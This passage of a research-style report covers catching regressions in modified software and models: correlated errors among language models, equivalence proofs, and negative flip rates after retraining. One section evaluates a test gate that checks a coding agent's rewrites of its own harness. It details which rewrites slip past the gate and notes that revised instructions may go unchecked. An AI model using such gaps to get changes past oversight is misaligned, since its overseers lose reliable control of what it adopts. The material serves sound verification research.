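The model counts every joint failure, whether or not the two wrong outputs match. Comparing the outputs still catches the failures where they differ, so E[θ²] is an upper limit on the inherited flaws that two separately written programs would share.

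The limit is higher for a predecessor and its candidate. Eckhardt and Lee assume that the two programs are independent draws from the population, but a modified copy is not independent because it keeps most of its predecessor's code. If the two versions were exact copies, they would fail together with probability E[θ], the failure rate of a single program. In the example with 2,000 hard inputs, joint failures would rise from 500 to 1,000, and the comparison would detect none of them. In the NASA distribution, the probability would rise from 6.0 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.0 × 10⁻⁴. A real candidate usually lies between an independent draw and an exact copy, and a candidate with only a small edit is very close to a copy.

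Debugging can also make versions more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* extends Eckhardt and Lee's approach to programs that improve through debugging, and weighs the gain in reliability against a possible loss of diversity. In the table's example, suppose that engineers correct all 400 candidate errors that the comparison flagged. The candidate now gets 9,600 inputs right, and its 400 remaining errors are all inherited. Repeating the comparison on the same inputs will flag 600 differences, all of them fixes, so it won't find any more of the candidate's errors.

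### How often language models share errors

Models from different companies are more like Eckhardt and Lee's separate programmers than a model and its retrained copy are, but they still make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on another, Stanford's Helm. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions both got wrong. The average was 60% on Helm, where choosing randomly among the wrong options would give 33%. It was 42% on the other leaderboard, where most questions have ten options and random choice would give 13%.

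Models agreed on wrong answers more often when they came from the same company or shared an underlying architecture. More accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even when their companies and architectures differed. Errors in the answer keys may explain part of this, since good models will tend to agree on a right answer that the key marks as wrong. But other explanations are plausible, such as overlapping training data, and the finding gives some reason to doubt that better models will check one another more reliably.

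One pair in the study resembles a predecessor and its candidate. Meta's Llama 3.2 90B, which processes images as well as text, seems to build on a text-only model closely related to Llama 3.1 70B. When both were wrong, they gave the same answer 97% of the time. In the table's example, the figure is 80% (400 of 500 joint errors). At 97%, 485 would go unflagged. A single pair can't establish a general rate, especially since a Google model and a Writer model with no publicly known connection agreed on 99.87% of their joint errors.

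Kim and colleagues also graded models using the answers of another model, the judge, as the key. Models less accurate than the judge scored too high, because the judge shared many of their errors, and more accurate models scored too low. A predecessor used as an answer key has the same problem. It marks the candidate's fixes as errors, and this penalty grows as the candidate improves.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) suggests that taking a majority vote among several other models is a poor way to find inherited flaws. On the questions in its legal test that models got wrong, the failing models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. Disagreement from other models can therefore be a good reason to doubt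 an answer on which predecessor and candidate agree, but somebody still has to find out which answer is right.

How much a second opinion helps depends on which model gives it. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter measure. Of all pairs of answers in which at least one is wrong, it calculates the share in which both are wrong in the same way. For the table's example, this would be 400 out of 1,300, or 0.31. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the paper's four illustrative pairs of models ranged from 0.021 to 0.465.

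These studies all used multiple-choice questions, which have only a few wrong answers. Unrelated models that write code or long answers should make exactly the same error less often, but a lightly retrained model may still repeat its predecessor's mistakes word for word.

### Proving that two programs are equivalent

More tests reduce the risk of a regression on an untested input, but only a proof can remove that risk. *Regression Verification*, by Strichman and Godlin, is an early proposal for such proofs. Its method proves that the new version gives the same outputs as the old one, without needing a specification.

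Godlin and Strichman's later article, *Regression verification*, gives two further reasons why this may be easier than proving a program correct. The problem splits naturally into smaller ones, and in most practical cases the statement to prove about loops and recursive functions (functions that call themselves) is already available, namely that the two versions have agreed so far.

A tool starts by pairing each function in the old program with its counterpart in the new one. It first compares the functions that call no others. Once it has proved that a pair always returns equal results for equal arguments, it can check the functions that call them without looking inside the pair again. For a recursive function, it assumes that the inner calls agree and proves that the outer call then agrees too. According to *Regression Verification for unbalanced recursive functions* (Strichman and Veitsman,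 2016), the effort depends on how much the programs differ in meaning rather than on their size. If the agent rewrote only the function that finds the end of a tool call, most of the parser would take little work to verify.

The usual result is a proof of partial equivalence, which means that if both programs receive equal inputs and finish, they return equal outputs. For the parser, this would establish the rule of identical outputs for every possible reply, not just the ten thousand logged ones. It would also prove that the new parser still turns "Anna's notes" into "Anna". But a rewrite that ran forever on any reply with a stray comma could still be partially equivalent to the old parser, so engineers need a separate proof that the new parser terminates.

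Partial equivalence is undecidable in general, as is the search for behavioural differences. For any program Q and input w, let program A always return 0, and let program B run Q on w and then return 1. If Q finishes on w, B returns 1, so A and B are not partially equivalent. If Q runs forever, B never returns anything, so A and B are partially equivalent because there is no finished run on which they could differ. A tool that could always decide whether A and B are partially equivalent could therefore always decide whether Q finishes on w, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that. Regression verification can still succeed on many real pairs of programs, but sometimes the tool will give up or run forever.

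The definition also fails when a program can give different outputs on the same input. Chaki, Gurfinkel and Strichman (2012) point out that under the standard definition such a program isn't even equivalent to itself. They were writing about programs whose parts run at the same time in an unpredictable order, but the same objection applies to a language model that samples its words.

### Proving that the new version is no worse

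Equivalence is also too strict for most modifications, since their purpose is to change behaviour. *Differential Assertion Checking* (Lahiri, McMillan and colleagues, 2013) proposes a weaker guarantee. It relies on assertions, statements in the code that must be true whenever the program reaches them, such as "this address is valid". The new version is correct relative to the old one if it violates no assertion on any input where the old version violates none.

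This is the rule that no old success may be lost, applied only to what the assertions cover. It has the same gap on inputs where the old version already failed.

Their example is a short routine that copies text from one area of memory to another. On each pass through its loop, the old version checks first whether it has reached the end of the text and then whether there is room left. The new version reverses the checks. The order matters when there is no room, because the old version still reads a character from an address that may be invalid. Proving that the new routine is safe on its own would require stating how large both memory areas are, how they relate, and what stays true on every pass. Proving relative safety only requires showing that the new routine reads and writes no address that the old one didn't. When the researchers swapped the two versions, the tool produced a counterexample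 in which the available size was zero.

Lahiri and colleagues merge the two programs into one that runs both on the same input, then use an ordinary verification tool to prove that if the old part hasn't failed, the new part hasn't either. They tried this on seven small examples, most of them 20 to 50 lines of open-source code before and after a security repair. The tool found the necessary intermediate statements by itself in six cases, and the researchers had to add one by hand in the seventh.

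The method also reduced the number of warnings. In 127 modified versions of seven C programs, a conventional check of the new version alone warned about possibly invalid memory accesses in 848 procedures. Checking relative to the old version reduced this to 290. Assuming that any procedures called by the one being checked behave the same in both versions reduced it further to 22, but that assumption can hide real regressions. Even without it, the check isn't a full proof, because the tool examined only two passes through each loop. A more exact method, which analysed whole programs at once, ran out of memory on the largest program, which had about 9,000 lines.

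### Proofs for neural networks

A basic neural network applies a fixed series of multiplications and additions, with a simple function between them, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. It has no loops that might run forever, so a tool can in principle decide whether two such networks are equivalent, but this may take hopelessly long. Each ReLU either passes a number on or blocks it, so 300 of them have up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations.

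Researchers use several definitions of equivalence. Two networks are ε-equivalent if their numerical outputs differ by less than a tolerance ε for every input in a given region. They are Top-1 equivalent if they always give the highest score to the same class, such as a particular handwritten digit. Neither definition implies the other. If one network scores two classes 0.51 and 0.49 and the other scores them 0.49 and 0.51, each score differs by only 0.02, but the networks choose different classes.

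*Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) proves that finding a violation of ε-equivalence is NP-complete. A tool can therefore quickly check a proposed violation, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. In *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024), Teuber, Kern and colleagues prove the same for Top-1 equivalence.

Some cases are manageable because the two networks are similar. *ReluDiff* (2020) pairs the neurons of the old network with those of the new one and works through both networks together, calculating at each layer how far apart the paired neurons' values can be. This gives much tighter limits than analysing each network separately and subtracting the results, which has to allow for the worst case in both at once. *NeuroDiff* (Paulsen, 2020) made the limits tighter and the calculations faster. Teuber and colleagues then improved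 the calculations again. On networks that classify handwritten digits, their tool proved ε-equivalence in 352 cases, compared with 175 for a leading general-purpose tool.

However, these proofs cover only small changes to particular images, or changes to a few chosen pixels. Teuber and colleagues explain that Top-1 equivalence is typically impossible to prove over large parts of the input space because it doesn't hold there. Removing parts of a network always changes some of its decisions. They therefore suggest requiring the same decision only where the old network's confidence reaches a threshold, such as 90%. On networks that classify particle collisions at CERN, their tool proved this weaker property in 77 cases and the general-purpose tool in 18. Some of these proofs applied only where the old network was at least 99.99999% confident, which the researchers call an extremely limited guarantee.

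This approach assumes that the old network's confident answers are correct. If one of those answers is wrong, a successful proof guarantees that the new network gives the same wrong answer.

*SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) relaxes the requirement in another way. A strict equivalence test fails a compressed network that deviates from the original on 0.5% of inputs just as it fails one that deviates on 10%. SimCert instead certifies that the outputs stay within the tolerance for at least a given share of the inputs in a region, such as 99.99%. It gets useful guarantees by using the fact that the difference between a network and its compressed copy usually varies little.

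The networks in these experiments are small. One group, designed to help aircraft avoid collisions, has five inputs and 300 neurons per network. The largest handwritten-digit networks that Li and colleagues report have three or four layers of 1,024 neurons. For the three-layer network, they could on average certify 99.99% of the inputs around an image if each pixel changed by no more than 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. With four layers, the limit fell to 0.017. Random changes within these limits will rarely make the two networks differ by more than the tolerance, but someone searching for exceptions may still find one.

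The dimensions of these networks imply fewer than five million parameters, while Llama 3.1 70B has about 70 billion and a more complicated structure. The engineers with the modified agent may therefore be able to prove that the parser has some property for every possible reply, but they have to rely on samples for the retrained model.

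## Experiments on changed program code, including agents that rewrite their own

Measuring how many faults a comparison catches is easiest in program code, because experimenters can make sure they know where the faults are. They can use faults that developers have already found and repaired, or have a language model make a bad edit on purpose.

### How often separately written programs fail together

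Eckhardt and Lee assumed a distribution of difficulty when they predicted that separately written programs would fail on the same hard inputs. Knight and Leveson counted such shared failures in real programs in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). This mattered in practice because some designers of safety-critical software wanted to write it twice and accept any output on which the two versions agreed. Researchers in two earlier experiments had also assumed that matching outputs were correct, so they could not have noticed an error that both versions shared.

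Knight and Leveson had 27 students each write a program from the same specification. Nine students were at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The program reads up to 100 radar points, works out which of 15 geometric conditions they meet, and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. For each input, they compared each program's 241 results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

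The programs were very reliable. Over a million inputs, six never failed, the average program failed about 700 times, and the worst failed 9,656 times, just under 1%. If the programs fail independently, their individual failure rates determine P₀, the probability that no program fails on a given input, and P₁, the probability that exactly one does. Two or more programs then fail together with probability 1 − P₀ − P₁, which implies about 126 joint failures in a million inputs. There were 1,255, about ten times as many, and the excess is about 100 times the standard deviation expected under independence. Eight programs failed at once on two of the inputs.

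In the published table, version 20, from Irvine, failed on all 323 inputs that version 8, from Virginia, failed on, and on 613 others. If the two programs failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would be less than one. A tester comparing the two programs' outputs would have found none of version 8's failures if the wrong outputs were the same, but the counts don't show whether they were.

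The shared faults were mostly subtle. Four programs compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one programmer allowed for an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused any of the shared faults, since other researchers had already used an earlier version and found its ambiguities.

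Knight and Leveson also warned that the result might not extend to other problems. The programs were short, between 327 and 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had less than a year's programming experience outside their degrees. Supporters of the voting method disputed the work, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of describing it inaccurately.

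Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. They used the same specification and 69 combinations of agent software, language model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 entry tests. In a million further tests, two or more of these programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. The excess is smaller than among the students' programs but still far too large to be chance. Ron and colleagues traced many of the joint failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, so they were more critical of the specification than Knight and Leveson had been.

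A second program was still useful despite the shared errors. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, while a group of three that voted failed on 131, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups never failed at all. However, different people wrote these programs, and a modified program will usually share more errors with its predecessor than these programs shared with each other.

### Turning the old version's behaviour into tests

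Neither experiment involved a regression, because none of the programs was a modification of another. Shamshiri, Just and colleagues studied regressions in *Do Automatically Generated Unit Tests Find Real Faults?* (2015), using a public collection of 357 faults that developers of five open-source Java projects had found and repaired. For each fault, the collection holds two versions of the code that differ only in that fault. The researchers treated the repaired version as the predecessor and the faulty version as the candidate, as though somebody had just introduced the fault.

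The experiment used three tools to generate unit tests from the repaired version, rather than running the two versions side by side. A unit test is a short program that calls one part of the code and checks the result. Each tool makes up inputs, runs the code on them, and writes assertions that fail if the results change. This automates the characterization tests that Feathers had programmers write by hand. A suite of tests counted as catching a fault if at least one test passed on the repaired version and failed on the faulty one because of that fault.

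One of the tools, Randoop, builds random sequences of calls. EvoSuite starts with random tests, then repeatedly selects, mixes and alters suites to execute more of the code. Since both depend on chance, the researchers had each produce ten suites for every fault. The third tool, a commercial product called AgitarOne, needed a person to operate it, so it produced only one suite per fault.

Together, the suites caught 199 of the 357 faults (55.7%), but that figure pools up to 21 suites per fault. A single suite caught its fault only 19.9% of the time. EvoSuite did best, with 145 faults (40.6%) caught by at least one of its ten suites, while AgitarOne caught 130 and Randoop 93. EvoSuite's results varied greatly between runs. Of its 145 faults, it caught 83 in more than half of its runs and only 38 in all ten. Passing a single generated suite is therefore rather weak evidence that a candidate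 has no new faults.

Of the 158 faults that no suite caught, 58 were in code that no test executed. Tests executed the other 100 at least once without failing. This can happen if a wrong value never reaches the output, or if it does but no assertion checks it. In the parser example, a test might send a reply with two tool calls and check only that the parser found two. A rewrite that swapped their arguments would pass. Tests therefore have to check the modified code's results closely as well as execute it.

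The catch rate depended heavily on the project. In JFreeChart, a library for drawing charts, the best tools caught 18 of 26 faults. In Google's Closure compiler, the best tool caught 27 of 133. The researchers suspected that two of the tools did poorly on Closure because much of its code is private, meaning outside programs can't call it directly.

The generated tests also failed for irrelevant reasons. On average, 21% of Randoop's tests were flaky, meaning they could pass and then fail on the same code, for instance because the result depended on the time of day. The researchers discarded tests until all the remaining ones had passed five times in a row. Of AgitarOne's failing tests, 46% failed for reasons unrelated to the fault, such as depending on a private part of the program that the other version didn't have.

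These figures are not false-alarm rates for an acceptance rule, because every candidate in the study contained a fault. Measuring false alarms would have required running the suites on harmless modifications too. The researchers also pointed out that a fault somebody repaired may differ from the faults people introduce when they modify working code, so the tools might do better or worse on true regressions.

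### Asking whether a difference was intended

Developers intend most of the differences they cause, so *Testora* (Pradel, 2025) tried to pick out the unintended ones automatically by checking each difference against the developer's own description of the change. This is close to the rule of no unintended change, except that the developer declares the intended change in an ordinary message written for colleagues.

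Testora examines pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared code base, each with a title and usually an explanation. It skips those that alter only documentation or tests. It also skips those that alter more than three of the main source files, because they tend to be too complex. For the rest, it prompts a language model to write up to 40 short programs that call the modified functions and print the results, half for normal use and half for unusual cases.

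Testora then runs each program on the code before and after the change. If the outputs differ, it repeats both runs to rule out chance, and removes lines from the end of the program for as long as the difference remains. It ignores cases where both versions crash, because the test is probably at fault.

The model then receives the pull request's description, the developers' discussion, the modified code, the test and both outputs. It answers five questions: whether the difference is noteworthy, whether it could be due to randomness, whether the test uses only public functions, whether its inputs are legal, and whether the difference matches what the developer intended. Testora raises an alarm only if all five answers indicate a real and unintended change.

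A pull request for SciPy, a scientific computing library, was meant to make an entropy function work with more types of array. After the change, the function's result for one list of 14 numbers rose from 2.3588 to 2.5285. The pull request's description gave no reason for results to change, so Testora flagged the difference. The developers confirmed the bug and fixed it.

Pradel ran the tool on batches of recent pull requests from four large Python projects over about six months. It found 30 changes with unintended effects. Nineteen were regressions the projects' own tests had missed, even though SciPy's tests alone take several hours of processor time. Thirteen of these were still in the code, so Pradel reported them. The developers confirmed 11 and fixed nine.

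The other 11 unintended changes were repairs. For example, a pull request meant to speed up grouping in pandas, a data analysis library, also stopped a crash when some values were missing. A strict rule against unintended changes would have stopped the 19 regressions, but it would also have blocked these 11 repairs, at least until somebody amended their descriptions. Testora instead reports its findings to a person, who can keep the repairs.

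To measure the accuracy of Testora's alarms, a researcher labelled 164 differences by hand and found that 139 were intended and 25 were not. If Testora had raised an alarm for every difference, only 15% of the alarms would have been right. With its default model, OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini, 55% were right, and it detected 67% of the unintended changes. With DeepSeek-R1, 83% of the alarms were right, but it detected only 42% of the unintended changes. With GPT-4o, when asked only whether the difference was intended, 80% of the alarms were right and it detected 64% of the unintended changes. These comparisons are rough, because with 25 unintended changes a single case changes the detection rate by four percentage points.

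The 67% covers only differences that Testora's tests had already exposed, so it doesn't measure the share of all regressions that Testora catches. In a separate set of 525 pull requests, Testora found a difference in 100. The study doesn't show how many of the other 425 contained a regression that no test triggered. Depending on the project, between 52% and 81% of the generated tests executed at least some of the modified code.

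A check took 12.3 minutes on average, mostly to build and run the two versions, and cost $0.003 in model fees at early 2025 prices. The bigger burden is probably the time people spend reviewing alarms, since nearly half are false. The method also needs a specific description of the change. If the agent in the parser example described its rewrite as "improve the handling of tool calls", a model could classify almost any difference as intended.

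### A gate for an agent that rewrites its own code

*Small but Mighty* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) stud­ies a situation much like the parser example, using the open-source coding agent mini-swe-agent. The agent's harness, the code that connects the language model to its tools, is a few hundred lines of Python. The researchers chose eight harness modules, including one that parses tool calls, and looked for a gate, an automatic check that a rewrite must pass before the agent adopts it.

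Testing each of an agent's rewrites on a real task takes a full run and produces a noisy score. The tests already in the agent's code repository run quickly, but people wrote them without the agent's edits in mind. A system called TeSearch has a language model write a new suite of tests from the unmodified module. It rejects a rewrite that fails any test the unmodified module passed.

TeSearch evaluates a suite partly by its coverage, the share of the module's executable lines that the tests run. As the Java experiment showed, tests can run a faulty line and still pass, so TeSearch also uses the mutation score. To calculate it, a tool makes many copies of the module, called mutants, each with one small change, such as "less than" in place of "less than or equal to". A suite kills a mutant if a test that passes on the original module fails on the mutant, and the mutation score is the share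 of mutants that the suite kills. A suite that ran every line of the parser but only checked that it returned something would have a coverage of 100% and a mutation score near zero.

TeSearch scores a suite by multiplying its coverage by its mutation score, so a suite with a coverage of 0.982 and a mutation score of 0.933 gets 0.916. If several suites tie for the highest score, TeSearch returns the smallest, because the gate runs the suite on every rewrite and a model has to read any failures.

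The search uses 50 calls to a language model per module. In the first few calls, TeSearch prompts the model for test suites without specifying a size. It uses the sizes of these suites to set up size ranges, each about 22% larger than the one before, and then keeps the best suites in every range. If it compared suites of all sizes together, large suites would replace small ones, because more tests usually catch more mutants.

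For each later call, TeSearch chooses a target size and usually shows the model two of the suites it has kept, one smaller and one larger than the target. It also shows the module's code, with notes marking the lines the stronger suite doesn't run and the mutants it doesn't kill. The model then writes a new suite to try to close those gaps. Models are poor at producing an exact number of tests, so TeSearch tracks how far off they are and adjusts its requests. It chooses target sizes where it expects the most improvement, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried. It starts to favour smaller suites only when the best product passes a threshold.

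The first trial of this method used 129 real Python modules and three different models. On average, the suites contained 29 to 39 tests and killed 92% to 98% of mutants that the search had not used. With GPT-5.4, the product averaged 0.916, against 0.831 for the best competing method. Pynguin, a search-based tool that doesn't use a language model, averaged 0.090 on the 40 modules it could handle.

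### What the gate caught and missed

To test the gate on revisions with known effects, Cheng and colleagues wrote 16 pairs of instructions for edits that an agent might make to save time or tokens, handle errors better or tidy its code. One instruction in each pair asks for an edit that leaves behaviour unchanged, and the other asks for a similar edit that goes wrong. For example, a program can safely store and reuse a function's result if it depends only on the function's inputs, but if the function reads the clock, the stored result goes out of date. In one revision that made this mistake, every message to the model carried the same old timestamp.

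GPT-5.4 wrote 512 revisions from these instructions. Two people checked each revision against its instruction and kept 470. Of these, 217 changed the module's behaviour and 253 were equivalent to the original.

The TeSearch gate rejected 130 of the 217 behaviour-changing revisions, or 59.9%. The repository's own tests rejected 55, or 25.3%. TeSearch also rejected 10 of the 253 equivalent revisions, a false-alarm rate of 4.0%, while the repository's tests rejected none. A decision took 3.5 seconds with TeSearch and 5.9 seconds with the repository's tests, and neither required a model call.

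| What the module does | Behaviour-changing revisions | Repository tests rejected | TeSearch rejected | TeSearch false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the agent's main loop | 17 | 9 (53%) | 10 (59%) | 2 of 41 |
| Runs commands and captures their output | 25 | 18 (72%) | 23 (92%) | 2 of 31 |
| Parses tool calls | 29 | 8 (28%) | 16 (55%) | 1 of 34 |
| Parses actions written as text | 25 | 1 (4%) | 14 (56%) | 1 of 35 |
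| Marks text for the model provider to store and reuse | 29 | 5 (17%) | 12 (41%) | 1 of 26 |
| Turns messages into plain text for display | 35 | 2 (6%) | 21 (60%) | 1 of 25 |
| Calls the model, retries failed calls and tracks cost | 38 | 1 (3%) | 16 (42%) | 2 of 25 |
| Merges configuration settings | 19 | 11 (58%) | 18 (95%) | 0 of 36 |

TeSearch rejected more of the changes than the repository's tests did in every module, but the margin varied widely. It was large in the modules that read or format text, but only one change in the main loop, which is no real evidence of an advantage there. The researchers explain that ordinary tests check whether a module does its job, whereas a suite selected to kill mutants also checks details, such as which character separates two fields or which error the module reports. For the tool-call parser, the closest match to the running example, the gate caught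 16 of 29 changes.

About 40% of the behaviour-changing revisions (87) still passed. The suites for the 129 other modules killed more than 90% of their mutants, so a high mutation score doesn't guarantee that a gate will catch a similar share of realistic mistakes. The two figures come from different modules and aren't strictly comparable, but the gap fits a warning from Shamshiri and colleagues that a suite can find many planted faults and still miss the ones developers actually make. A typical mutant changes one operator or value. An edit that drops information needed only after a rare error may go unnoticed unless a test produces that error.

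The false-alarm figures are based on small counts. With 10 rejections out of 253, the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 7%, and with none out of 253 it could be as high as 1.2%. The two people who checked the revisions agreed well but not perfectly, so some of the apparent misses and false alarms may be labelling errors.

The value of the gate also depends on how often the agent's rewrites go wrong. Nearly half the revisions in the experiment changed behaviour, because the researchers had asked for equal numbers that changed it and preserved it. If an agent instead proposed 100 rewrites, with 10 harmful and the rest equivalent to the old code, TeSearch would reject 6 of the harmful ones and 3 or 4 of the others at the measured rates. More than a third of its rejections would be false alarms, compared with 7% in the experiment. Of the rewrites that the agent adopted, 4.4% would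 be harmful, compared with 7.7% with the repository's tests and 10% with no gate.

This calculation treats every rewrite that changes behaviour as harmful, but some could be improvements. TeSearch instructs the model to write only tests that the old module passes, so if one of them checked a file name with an apostrophe, the gate would reject a rewrite that fixed the old module's handling of such names. A suite that checks the old behaviour in more detail will block more repairs.

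The experiment does not show how often the gate would reject an improvement, because every behaviour-changing instruction described an edit going wrong and none of the 217 revisions was a deliberate improvement. Pradel found 11 accidental repairs among 30 unintended changes, which suggests that such cases are fairly common in ordinary development, though those changes came from large libraries and not from an agent's harness. An agent could declare a repair in advance and ask someone to update the affected tests, but the gate that Cheng and colleagues tested had no such exception.

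The experiment also compared the gate only with the repository's tests. Much of TeSearch's advantage might come simply from having a model write tests for these modules, and a suite from a single request might have caught nearly as many changes. The gate could also add tests after the agent proposes a revision, as Testora does. TeSearch writes its suite beforehand, so it can't target the details that a particular edit will affect. Tests aimed at the modified lines might catch some of the 87 changes that got through, but they would require model calls and extra time for every rewrite.

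GPT-5.4 made each revision as instructed, following a fixed list. An agent that chooses its own improvements may make different mistakes. It may also revise its written instructions, which unit tests of its code may not check.

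## Experiments on retrained models: old successes that turn into errors

Researchers can plant a realistic fault in a parser more easily than in a retrained language model. To find out what retraining breaks, they give the old and retrained models the same test with known answers and count the regressions, called negative flips, and the fixes, called positive flips.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counted the flips in five updates, each within a single family of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table covers three of their six tests: multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU-Pro), school maths problems (GSM8K) and short programming tasks (MBPP). It shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, and the share of the predecessor's right answers that the new version got wrong.

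| Update | MMLU-Pro accuracy | Successes lost | GSM8K accuracy | Successes lost | MBPP accuracy | Successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | +2.1 | 29.3% | +3.1 | 2.6% | +2.8 | 13.5% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | −0.6 | 29.1% | +4.8 | 8.1% | +2.2 | 10.1% |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | +1.8 | 28.3% | +12.7 | 23.6% | +9.4 | 14.0% |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | +8.2 | 27.4% | +9.2 | 4.2% | +8.5 | 11.7% |
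| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | +14.2 | 24.7% | +35.6 | 4.9% | +15.0 | 12.9% |

Accuracy rose in 14 of these 15 comparisons, but in all 15 the new version failed some questions that the old one had answered correctly. Qwen3 gained 2.1 points on 3,000 MMLU-Pro questions, a net gain of about 63 questions. The new version corrected roughly 428 of the old version's errors (positive flips) and failed roughly 365 questions that the old version had answered correctly (negative flips). Mistral's score rose by 1.8 points on a harder maths test, but the new version failed 248 of the 449 problems that the old one had solved.

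Many of the lost successes on MMLU-Pro may have been lucky guesses. The models had to choose an answer without reasoning first, and Qwen2.5 got only 1,245 of the 3,000 questions right. A new model can miss a question that the old one guessed correctly without having become worse at anything. The flips on this test tended to be on questions where the old model had been unsure. On the programming tasks, the old model's confidence predicted flips much less well, so luck is a less convincing explanation there.

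Each model also answered each question only once, so a loss as small as Qwen3's 2.6% on GSM8K may be partly due to the chance variation that Kübler and colleagues measured. Repeated runs help distinguish consistent successes from lucky ones. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it* (2026) compares two current models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol, on 25 solvable engineering problems. The uncertainty intervals for their first-run scores overlapped, but Astra solved all 25 problems in all three runs, while Sol solved only 16 of them in all three.

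### The negative flip rate

The usual measure of these losses comes from image classification, where a network assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, defined the negative flip rate as

NFR = (1/N) × Σ 1[P(xᵢ) = yᵢ and C(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ],

where N is the number of test items, yᵢ is the right answer to item xᵢ, and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. In the earlier example with 300 regressions among 10,000 inputs, the NFR is 3%. Sheng and Lu divide by the number of items that the predecessor got right, so their 29.3% for Qwen3 on MMLU-Pro would be 12.2% by this formula. Readers who compare flip rates from different papers need to check which version each one uses.

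Yan and colleagues at Amazon tested their measure on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they moved from a small network, ResNet-18, to a larger one, ResNet-50, the error rate fell by 4.39 percentage points, from 30.24% to 25.85%. The NFR was 4.89%. For every 10,000 pictures, the new network therefore corrected about 928 of the old one's errors and made 489 new ones.

Flips appeared even without a gain in accuracy. Two copies of another network, trained on the same pictures from different random starting values, both reached 78.3% accuracy but differed on 10.4% of the pictures. If half of those were negative flips, replacing one copy with the other would give a negative flip rate (NFR) of 5.2%. Even when both versions started from the same pretrained network, the NFR was 7.77% in a test on photographs of plants and animals.

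A weaker new model has more chances to flip, so Yan and colleagues also divided the NFR by the value to expect if the two versions made errors independently:

relative NFR = NFR / [(1 − predecessor's error rate) × candidate's error rate].

For the move to ResNet-50, this gives 0.0489 / (0.6976 × 0.2585), or about 27%. The two networks were right on the same pictures far more often than independent networks would be. Eckhardt and Lee's model of varying difficulty predicts this, since both networks tend to get the easy pictures right.

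More training data doesn't reliably reduce flips. In *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets*, Benkert, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2024) repeatedly added labelled pictures to a training set and retrained the network. Accuracy kept rising, but the NFR fell on a test with 10 classes and rose on one with 100. It also fell when they kept only 5 or 20 of the 100 classes. They suggest that with many classes there are few training examples of each, so a new batch shifts the boundaries between classes more.

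Kübler and colleagues found that even compressing a model can change many of its answers without lowering its accuracy. An ordinary test set may also include none of the inputs whose answers change. DiffChaser, a tool that Xiaofei Xie and colleagues published in 2019, therefore searches for inputs on which a network and its compressed copy disagree.

### Training the new model to keep old successes

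A team could get an NFR of zero by keeping the old model, but it would also give up every improvement. Yan and colleagues looked for a compromise and called it focal distillation. In ordinary distillation, a network learns to reproduce the scores that another network gives to each class. Focal distillation adds this to normal training in three steps:

1. The predecessor scores every training picture, and the trainer notes which ones it labels correctly.
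2. For each picture, the new network pays the usual penalty for a wrong label, plus a second penalty that grows with the distance between its scores and the predecessor's.
3. The trainer multiplies the second penalty by α + β if the predecessor was right about the picture, and by α alone if it was wrong.

Their preferred values, α = 1 and β = 5, penalize a departure from the predecessor six times as heavily where the predecessor was right as where it was wrong. The table shows results for the variant that compares the networks' raw scores.

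| What changed | NFR without | NFR with | Error without | Error with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the random start | 6.44% | 2.35% | 30.29% | 30.47% |
| Larger network | 4.89% | 2.92% | 25.85% | 26.53% |
| Twice the pictures per class | 3.98% | 2.85% | 23.65% | 24.77% |
| 500 classes added to 500 | 8.05% | 7.37% | 23.65% | 25.11% |
| Larger network and more data | 3.56% | 2.44% | 23.81% | 27.90% |

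Focal distillation worked best where the update itself brought no improvement. With a larger network, it removed 40% of the negative flips but lost about 0.7 of the 4.4 points of improvement. The trade-off is much worse in the last row, where the team would avoid 112 negative flips per 10,000 pictures but accept 409 more errors in total.

The method seems to work partly because the new network imitates some of the predecessor's mistakes. Setting α to zero limits the imitation to cases the predecessor got right. In the first experiment in the table, that left the NFR at 5.25%, compared with 3.90% for ordinary distillation, which imitates everything equally. Yan and colleagues explain that the new network has to learn the old one's behaviour from all the pictures, including those the old one got wrong. With a very large β of 20, both the flips and the errors were worse than with no treatment.

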